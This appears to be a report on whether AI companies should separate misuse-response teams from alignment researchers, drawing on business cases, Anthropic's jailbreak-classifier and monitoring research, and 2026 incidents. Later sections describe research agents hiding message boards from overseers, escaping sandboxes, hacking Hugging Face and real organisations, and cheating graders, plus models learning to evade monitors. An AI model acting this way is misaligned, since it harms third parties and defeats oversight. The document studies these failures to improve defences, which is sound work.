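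In 2000 Curley appointed a new head of the website and kept its staff and working methods separate, but he had the leaders of the newspaper, website and television operations meet every day. He also tied executives' bonuses to the growth of all three and dismissed 40% of his executive team. The company made $60 million during the internet crash, partly because the website's profits were now significant.

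Like OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was reportedly short of computing power, the first version of the website had independence but too few resources.

In 1991 Glenn Bradley, president of the contact lens maker Ciba Vision, cancelled dozens of small research projects on conventional lenses and gave the whole corporate research budget to six ambitious new projects. The new projects had their own staff, but their leaders all reported to the same executive, who managed conflicts with the older business. The company's annual sales rose from about $300 million to over $1 billion in ten years.

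### How much can a company learn from the 35 attempts?

The difference between success rates of over 90% and 0% is too large to attribute to luck, even in a small study. But the companies chose their own designs, which is a bigger problem than the study's size. A company with strong leaders may have been more likely to choose an ambidextrous design and also more likely to succeed with any other. The initiatives that switched designs are more informative, because each can be compared with its own past, but their leaders often changed other things at the same time. For example, Curley's new bonuses and dismissals may have mattered more than his reorganisation.

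The categories also make the result less surprising, because a team that O'Reilly and Tushman call "unsupported" is likely to fail for lack of support, whether or not it is separate. They counted an attempt as successful if it did well commercially or if the company applied something it had learned, which leaves room for judgement. They were also testing a theory they had proposed in 1996.

*Organizational Designs and Innovation Streams*, a 2010 journal article from the same research group, also found ambidextrous designs more effective, but it covers only 22 innovations in 13 business units. The 2004 total of 35 may have counted some initiatives twice, since 11 of them changed design, so there may have been fewer than 35 independent cases.

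For an AI company, the study is better evidence against isolating researchers from senior management than for any particular arrangement. Its measures of success also suit new products such as contact lenses, which can be judged by their sales. Long-term alignment research may go years without a practical result, so senior managers could find it harder to tell whether a protected research team was doing well.

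### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft already had a specialist security group and a security response centre when it faced a security crisis in the early 2000s. Howard (2000), in *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative*, described the group as a central team that trained developers and advised on many of the company's products. But Windows still had serious weaknesses, and a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) infected more than 300,000 Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*.

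In January 2002, Bill Gates sent employees a memo that made security a company-wide priority. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) traces the memo partly to a book on secure programming that Gates had loved. At the end of that month, about four people trained the 8,500 employees who contributed to Windows. The employees filled a room for about 950 people ten times, Steve Lipner of Microsoft recalled in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. On February 1, they all stopped their normal work to focus on security. They began by working out how someone might attack each part of Windows, and a developer had to sign off on every file.

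Reports differ on how long the interruption lasted. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported that the Windows division had stopped writing new code for its next server version during February. According to a news report carried by Information Security News that month, Howard said the initiative would "fizzle out" if Microsoft limited it to February. In July, Gates told customers that more than 8,500 engineers had stopped work for two months, as Olavsrud reported in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (2002). Microsoft may have planned to stop for a month and then needed longer.

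The security effort had cost more than $100 million by then, mostly because developers had stopped writing new code, according to *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002). Spread over 8,500 people for two months, $100 million is about $5,900 per person per month, which seems low for Microsoft engineers. Some of them may have stopped for less time, or the total may leave out some costs. But if everyone did stop for two months, Windows lost about 17% of a year's normal engineering work.

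This did not make Windows secure at once. A year after the memo, the security analyst Russ Cooper thought Microsoft still had to do more (Redmond Channel Partner, *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*, 2003). The company then began to make security part of everyday development. Early versions of its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps for building software, appeared in late 2003, and senior leaders made it mandatory in 2004 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*). Some product teams criticised the new process. Lipner and Howard, who both worked on the security push, later described how the lifecycle developed from it in *Inside the Windows Security Push* (2023).

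Microsoft's experience shows that a large enough crisis can override team boundaries. The company had separate security specialists, but thousands of developers still had to stop their work. They were a sensible choice because they had written the code and knew how to fix it. Alignment researchers don't have that advantage in most misuse cases, though they might if the weakness was in a training method they had designed. The developers were also working on a product, so this is not an example of a company interrupting long-term research.

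### Where the four cases agree and conflict

In all four cases, somebody senior had to enforce the choice between urgent and long-term work. Google's managers have to send work back to developers who may not want it, and Curley and Bradley removed executives who resisted their plans. Repenning and colleagues proposed strict limits on the number of projects because they expected managers to add more if given any discretion.

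Protecting one kind of work also meant doing less of another. Google passes excess work to product developers, Ciba Vision cancelled smaller research projects, and Microsoft halted work on Windows. A rule that alignment researchers can't leave their projects is therefore incomplete without a plan for who will handle the extra misuse cases, or which cases can wait.

O'Reilly and Tushman disagree with Google about how much to separate people who do different kinds of work. The founder of Google's site reliability engineering team blamed the traditional split between developers and operations staff for conflict and mistrust. He put urgent work and long-term projects in the same team, and engineers can move easily between that team and product development. O'Reilly and Tushman found that new work did better in a separate unit. Skills may explain the difference. Google's reliability engineers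 work on the same systems in both roles, so they can learn from an alert what to fix next. That model suits researchers who build misuse classifiers, but it is a poor fit for an alignment researcher whose project has little to do with current abuse.

The cases also conflict on how to handle a backlog. Google's storage team dropped most of its old tasks with almost no harm, while Repenning and colleagues warned that fixing only the important problems in a product would create more work later. Both can be right, because ignoring an obsolete request has no consequences, whereas an unfixed fault in a product reaches its customers. A response team could safely close duplicate reports of an account it has already banned, but not an unexamined report of someone planning an attack.

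Microsoft stopped adding new code while its developers looked for weaknesses, whereas the company in Repenning's model tries to deal with the extra work and still launch everything on time. This difference may explain why a huge interruption led to better preventive work at Microsoft, when the model seems to predict endless firefighting.

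## What knowledge is lost when the groups stop sharing?

If misuse-response staff and alignment researchers stop sharing information, the researchers lose real examples of attacks and the chance to see whether their methods work in customer use. Response teams lose help with classifiers, monitors and ways to find patterns in millions of conversations. Putting the groups under separate managers can slow these exchanges, and denying each group access to the other's files can stop them entirely. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has more reason to publish its successes than its failures.

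### Classifiers trained on written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers* how they built the first version of Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, starting from a list of written rules called a "constitution". In their chemistry example, the model may explain the properties of household chemicals but not help someone buy or purify restricted ones.

A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests then wrote sample questions and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques so that the classifiers would recognise a forbidden topic in many forms. They trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers. The second updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

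None of this required researchers to read customers' conversations. Even the extra examples of harmless requests came from contractors. But for testing, the researchers needed attackers and real traffic.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One participant seemed to have succeeded because, although the classifier caught the harmful answer, the software around it let through up to 128 more tokens after the warning. Researchers who tested only the classifier would have missed this flaw in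 the software.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. An improved version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of its training, while Claude without classifiers blocked 14%. The improved version raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of all requests in Anthropic's real traffic, many of them presumably from people who had done nothing wrong.

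### What real traffic adds

Anthropic has since replaced this design. Further testing had shown that attackers could disguise an answer to look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) therefore tried an *exchange classifier*, which checks the request and the answer together.

Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in about 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier in about 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older system's, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally weak, the exchange classifier would do this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

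The researchers set both the older system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older system refused 0.073% of requests and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Researchers with only the public data would have expected the two systems to refuse customers' requests equally often.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older system, so the researchers put a check that uses less compute in front of it. In the final design, it is a *linear probe*, which takes numbers Claude's neural network already computes, multiplies them by learned weights, and adds up the results to get a score. For one mid-sized open model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

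Training the probe was tricky because each label applied to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues gave each position in the text this weight during training:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ)

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens, and the sum covers every position *s* in the exchange. If an exchange had three positions with scores of −4, −2 and 3, the last would get over 99% of the weight, so the probe learns mostly from the part that looks harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same formula heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

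When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a larger classifier checks it too, and the system combines their scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. For a month from December 1, 2025, the researchers ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment" alongside the live system. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It adds only about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

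In about 1,700 hours, attackers found one serious weakness in this version and no universal jailbreak, though one may still exist. Bug bounty participants had also failed to find one in an intermediate version, but experts outside the bounty then succeeded with automated tools and a lot of effort.

The result drew on knowledge from both groups. The probe grew out of Anthropic's interpretability research, and 14 of the paper's 29 authors worked on infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. Interpretability researchers could have designed a probe alone, but they could not have measured how many customers it would turn away without the live system.

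### Learning from a single attack

A response team's most useful contribution may be a single example of a successful attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defence could learn from so little, using six known jailbreak methods against three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so the results are better evidence that the idea can work than of how well it would work today.

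The researchers gave each defence one successful example of each of six attack methods. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per method, using the same trick to make different harmful requests. For the most successful defence, they used these variations and a set of harmless requests to retrain a small model that screens what users type. They tested it on new attacks that used the same methods and on altered versions of the methods that it had not seen.

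This defence cut the success rate of the familiar methods by 99.6% and of the altered ones by 93.6%, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time across both tests when the researchers retrained the screening model on the full set of variations, compared with about 12% when they retrained it on copies of the original examples.

With a defence this effective, a slow handover can do more harm than the remaining gaps in the classifier. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds 50 times a day until the company retrains its classifier, which prevents 99.6% of those successes. If the response team takes a week to pass on an example of the jailbreak, attackers succeed 350 times in that week. After the retraining, they would need almost five years to succeed another 350 times, or more than three months if they all switched to altered versions of the jailbreak.

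Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could recognise a successful jailbreak after the event, and wrote that responding quickly would require well-defined internal procedures. They warned against relying on this approach when a single harmful answer could do great damage. But for less dangerous misuse, response staff may be able to handle new jailbreaks without researchers once the software exists.

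### A bypass in June 2026

Anthropic had to adapt a defence quickly after it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

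By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This resembles what Peng and colleagues proposed, although Anthropic did not say whether it used their method. Its classifier had a more noticeable drawback than the fix in their experiment, because it flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

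Anthropic can reduce such false alarms later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an update that, in tests, cut how often biology questions triggered a switch to a weaker model by about 85%. People with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results were among those expected to benefit. To find mistakes like these, researchers need to see what harmless users ask as well as examples of attacks.

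In the month before launch, Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from various teams. It did not name the teams, so it is unclear whether alignment researchers were among them. Either way, the work still needed more people despite good access to information.

After the incident, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much more a jailbreak lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A company could use a scale like this to protect researchers' time, for example by asking for their help only with jailbreaks rated 3 or 4.

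The Amazon case would have tested such a rule severely. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could show how to exploit the one in question. On the new scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools scores 0. Yet this jailbreak led to the suspension of Anthropic's newest models, so the company would have wanted its best people working on it whatever its rating.

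### Finding patterns in a million conversations

Researchers can also help response teams find misuse that nobody has reported. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study conversations without people reading them one by one. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The software discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose descriptions still contain private information. An analyst can then start from a broad subject, such as writing, and work down to narrower ones.

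The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated, whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

Anthropic's trust-and-safety staff used Clio to find a group of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Staff also ran Clio after the company released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, because they didn't expect to have anticipated every problem.

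Clio also helped reveal mistakes in the safety classifiers. A Claude model rated how worrying each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often the classifiers flagged that group. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the researchers found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for résumé help and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which broke Anthropic's rules.

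This method treats Claude's ratings as correct, so a bad rating can look like a classifier's mistake. Anthropic has also changed its classifiers since 2024, so these errors may be gone. The company still studies usage on a large scale. According to *Societal Impacts*, a page about one of Anthropic's research teams, the company uses the findings to change Claude's behaviour and create new tests.

Alignment researchers also want real conversations, because models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from May and June 2026, highlights work in which replaying real conversations gave a more accurate measure of how often models misbehave. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, the speaker similarly explained that real deployments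 had exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

### How much does misuse work help with misalignment?

Separating the groups does more harm if work on misuse also helps prevent misalignment. People disagreed about whether it helps when Dave Orr, the new head of Anthropic's Safeguards team, advertised for machine-learning experts in a 2025 post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*.

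One commenter argued that most people who could do these jobs could do something better, such as working on misalignment. The commenter considered misalignment the greater danger and thought misuse through a company's own service was much closer to a solution, or at least to a cheap one. Better safeguards at Anthropic would not prevent misuse of stolen models, other companies' models, or models that anyone can download, which the commenter put 6 to 12 months behind the best. Alignment research at one company, however, might make several companies' models safer.

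Orr agreed that alignment was extremely important, but said that good safeguards at Anthropic could encourage competitors to improve theirs, and that Anthropic's work had "meaningfully influenced" him at Google DeepMind. When someone asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its research on safeguards, he said it planned to.

Another commenter thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that it might help with misalignment, through both its methods and its effect on policy. The commenter was unsure how much it would help, but thought it reasonable to believe that it could do about as much good as fairly thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment team, especially if someone chose projects with misalignment in mind. Even so, the commenter advised people who cared most about misalignment to join the alignment team by default.

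Both commenters would send most such people to alignment research first, but they disagreed about whether safeguards work could be a good way to reduce the same risk.

Later events partly support the first commenter. Classifiers against chemical and biological weapons became cheap, and downloadable models are still only months behind the best. But the problem is harder in cybersecurity, as Orr had warned, because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. Anthropic chose to block many harmless requests in Fable 5 for this reason. Orr's experience is also evidence against the claim that safeguards at one company don't help at others, although it is only one person's testimony.

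Alignment research would probably gain something from misuse-response work. Sharma and colleagues wrote that researchers could adapt their classifiers to misalignment by changing the constitution. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes many largely independent defences against a misaligned model, including monitoring soon after release. A company that already runs probes on live traffic has much of what it needs for that monitoring.

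The main doubt is that a misaligned model might itself try to evade the monitor. In misuse, the user is the one trying to evade it, and the model's internal activity may still reveal the attack. The same research digest mentions a finding that models trained on descriptions of monitors learned to evade them. A probe that catches thousands of jailbreaks may therefore do worse against a model that is trying to avoid detection. Examples of misalignment are also scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues could test their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the safeguards, but researchers can't recruit misaligned models to produce a similar test set.

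Experience of running live systems seems likely to carry over from misuse to misalignment, but success rates against jailbreakers are much less likely to carry over. Researchers building monitors lose the most when the groups stop sharing, while those working on the theory of how to align far more capable systems may lose very little.

### Separate managers or closed files?

A company can give the groups separate managers and still let them exchange most of this knowledge. The table compares that arrangement with one in which researchers cannot access the response team's files. The effects it lists are inferred from the cases above, since no company has published a comparison.

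| Knowledge | Separate managers, shared files | Closed files |
|---|---|---|
| An example of a new jailbreak | May arrive late unless someone is responsible for passing it on | Researchers have to invent attacks or buy them through bug bounties |
| How often a classifier refuses real customers | Researchers can ask for a test on live traffic | Researchers have to estimate it from public conversations |
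| A classifier's common mistakes | Researchers can study them, but another team may have to agree to the fix | Response staff may see the mistakes without knowing how to correct them |
| Uses of a model that nobody expected | Researchers can look through summaries | Researchers don't know what to ask for |

The loss in the last row is the hardest to fix with a formal request process, because nobody would have thought to ask whether the classifiers were confusing Dungeons & Dragons characters with real violence. A researcher who wants a refusal rate can ask for one, and a manager can approve or reject the request.

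Even if the groups can read each other's files, having separate managers can delay a better classifier, because the engineers who have to install it may have other priorities. Many staff had other priorities when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards.

To limit interruptions, the response team could send researchers a short weekly summary and reserve urgent messages for new kinds of attack.

### Privacy and confidential cases

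Some information should stay restricted, because people tell AI models about their health, work and relationships, and most have done nothing to justify an investigation. At Anthropic, only a small number of designated trust-and-safety staff may read conversations flagged for breaking its rules, and they do so in a secure environment.

Clio has separate privacy rules for research on general usage and for safety investigations. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the privacy checks for general research reduced private information in the final summaries to undetectable levels. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can see the results and trace them to individual accounts. An alignment researcher might therefore learn that many people use Claude for a certain task but not which accounts seem to be abusing Claude.

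Privacy protections can hide things that researchers would want to know. A new kind of attack may start with one or two accounts, and the research version of Clio would omit it because it removes groups below a minimum size. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that even without that rule, Clio was no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Summaries may still expose private information, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract it.

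Confidentiality also protects investigations and safeguards. A suspect who hears about an inquiry can change accounts, and an outside partner may share evidence only if few people will see it. According to Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak also becomes more dangerous as it becomes easier to find. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to protect the system. If models can learn to evade monitors from descriptions of them, a company should also keep those descriptions out of its training data, including any in internal documents.

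None of these reasons requires a complete barrier, because researchers rarely need to know who the attacker was. An investigator could remove the names from a successful jailbreak and share only the technique. If the original text was too sensitive to share, an authorised colleague could use Peng and colleagues' method to generate variations and share those instead. Someone would have to check that the variations didn't repeat private details, and nobody has shown that a classifier trained only on them would work as well as one trained with the original.

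Researchers' classifiers would still lose some accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues thought that training data more like real traffic could improve their classifiers, and artificial examples can only approximate real traffic. A company may reasonably accept slightly worse classifiers to protect its customers' privacy. But withholding a refusal rate or a list of common false alarms doesn't protect their privacy, because researchers can use these without learning anything about a particular customer.

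## Who investigates when it is unclear whether a user or the model caused the harm?

The security team usually starts the investigation, because the first sign tends to be strange activity on a computer system. A company can't divide cases between a misuse team and an alignment team until it knows the cause, which can take weeks to establish. In the most serious incidents of 2026, the companies' own models turned out to have carried out the attacks, and explaining their behaviour was a job for alignment researchers.

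### One log, several explanations

Suppose an AI company notices one of its models trying stolen passwords on a stranger's server. A customer may have told it to do so, or a criminal may have taken over the customer's account. Or the customer may have asked for something harmless, and the model chose a break-in as the quickest way to get it. The first two cases are misuse and the third is misalignment, but the server's records could look the same in all three. Banning the account would stop a malicious customer but do little about a model that might behave the same way for the next customer.

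OpenAI disclosed a similar case in September 2026. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), one of the company's models couldn't get information it needed, so it searched public code for exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts, then made up earnings data. An investigator who saw only the search for keys might reasonably have suspected a fraudster.

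Automatic monitoring doesn't remove this uncertainty. OpenAI checks whether customers' AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) are following instructions when they do something risky, such as deleting data. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, warns that a flag does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. A person still has to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. The check also runs separately from the agent's work, so the agent may have finished before anyone looks.

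### How OpenAI learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Agents that should have been working alone found a way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. In July, agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, though no human had directed them to do this.

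The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that several groups noticed part of the problem before anyone understood all of it.

| Date | Who noticed | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An unnamed team at OpenAI | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team | Agents had overloaded an internal service and caused an outage |
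| By July 16 | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in, but nobody knew which model they used |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring | There was unusual activity involving internal credentials |
| July 20 | OpenAI's investigators | This activity was connected to the attack on Hugging Face |

The leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board. Their team fixed the faults it had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The hacking tests then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

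This is the best public example of an AI company suffering because one group's knowledge didn't reach another. OpenAI did not describe any rule that stopped the first team from sharing what it saw, so the incident is not evidence against a formal barrier. The company blamed weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and how it passed those warnings on. The incident also fell under both its AI safety and cybersecurity response plans. The staff who opened a security incident on July 5 correctly interpreted the evidence they had.

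Hugging Face had even less information. Its July 16 disclosure, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, attributed the attack to an automated security-research tool running on an unknown model. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face could therefore learn a great deal about what the agents had done without learning whether a criminal, a researcher or nobody had sent them, while OpenAI held the records that could settle the question.

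### Two investigations of the same event

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it needed to know what its models had done and why. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the models' actions inside both companies' networks, according to an update to a statement by OpenAI (2026). METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour, while OpenAI's staff reviewed records of training and testing.

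The second question was for alignment researchers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. As a result, many kept attacking Hugging Face for days for no benefit. A threat investigator can trace an intruder from server to server without being able to explain why the agents kept going.

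OpenAI also tested whether its normal protections would have helped. Adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left these protections out to measure what the models could do, and it wasn't running its monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests either. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it had improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack, so this was an unusually easy test.

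### What OpenAI stopped in August

OpenAI first halted its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

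*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety. Work on products and some other research continued. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting the investigators' time.

A pause in training can put more pressure on alignment researchers. OpenAI said it would not start its largest run until it had more evidence that its models were aligned, so the run depended on the researchers who could produce that evidence. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. That may have increased the total amount of alignment work while making it more urgent, though the company did not say where these people came from or whether any long-term projects stopped.

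OpenAI had to move many experiments into more secure computing environments before they could resume, and it gave safety and alignment work priority. This was a more concrete promise than its earlier offer of 20% of computing power to its Superalignment team, because it covered a specific bottleneck and took effect immediately. But alignment work includes experiments to find out whether the next model cheats, so this priority doesn't necessarily help long-term research.

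### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's new monitoring uses classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. The classifiers send possible problems to slower automated investigators, which look at the model's reasoning, the tools it used and what happened before and after. If something concerning turns up, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.

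When the system finds a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together, so nobody has to decide first whether the case belongs to security or alignment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

A lot can still happen in an hour. If the 17,000 events at Hugging Face had been spread evenly over a 48-hour weekend, there would have been about 350 an hour. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

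The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run a model, so an experiment that used 1,000 hours of processor time to run one would need about 200 more. In August the rule covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and for Astra it covered every use with tools. An alignment researcher studying how such models behave as agents would have to find this extra compute unless OpenAI adds it to the team's budget.

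The staff time required depends on how often the alarm goes off. The Google manager estimated that each interruption loses a person a couple of hours. At that rate, ten false alarms a week would take up half of one researcher's time if one researcher answered each, or two and a half people's time if five did. OpenAI's "research teams" may also be the people training the model, who could stop a run without help from alignment researchers.

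A quick decision is only useful if the people making it can recognise a real problem. Before the summer, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model learns by reward), but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives. As a result, Anthropic trained models in some of these environments for longer than it should have. Leaving alignment researchers off the paging list would save them some interruptions, but it could make mistakes like this more likely.

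### Another escape in September

The August measures didn't prevent another incident on September 20, when an OpenAI research model got limited internet access from a restricted training environment. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. A kill switch had also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

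While that pause was still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. One of its three parts covers investigating misalignment incidents. The company thinks structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If it follows these guidelines, explaining the last incident could become part of getting permission for the next run, and everyone would have to wait if the researchers were busy.

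OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the procedures that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Monitoring has expanded to cover all internal uses of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

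Faster shutdowns should reduce the damage, leaving less to trace through other companies' systems. They do less to shorten the study of why a model tried to escape, and wider monitoring will probably find more cases to study. OpenAI puts its protections for released models under one heading for both misuse and misalignment, which makes sense if the same monitors catch both.

### Anthropic's changing diagnosis

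Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs of its hacking tests. It began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. On July 27, it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

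A follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the office of US Representative Casar, pointed out that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The letter also argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring at the time, since another company's announcement prompted the review.

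Fault was hard to assign. Anthropic had told Claude to break into a fictional target and had said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the internet open. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Yet the three models involved had behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and an unreleased research model stopped.

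By August 31, Anthropic was giving more weight to the models' part in what happened. It blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This later account also covered an incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that case, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain what it did.

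Anthropic didn't wait to bring alignment researchers into the July cases. Its researchers reran the models with small changes to their surroundings and examined the models' internal activity to find out what the models had believed. If Anthropic had assigned the cases strictly by cause, it might have given them to the security team on July 30 and had to bring in alignment researchers a month later.

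Besides stopping its hacking tests, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to catch attempts to escape. At the end of August, some were still paused pending a manual review or a better classifier. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The pause is consistent with that statement, because a company can suspend the riskiest training tasks and continue with the rest.

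Some of the work that followed the July incidents was also useful for long-term research. Anthropic suspected that rewarding models for cheating in training had contributed to their recklessness, so it trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before the extra training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment doesn't prove what caused the incidents, but long-term researchers care about how training shapes a model's later conduct anyway. Keeping them out of the investigation would have left them more time for their planned work, but they would have missed a good experiment.

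### Legal deadlines

California and the European Union both set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

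The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its deadline for a first report depends on the harm and starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Rule | Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
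| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the EU code, the company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

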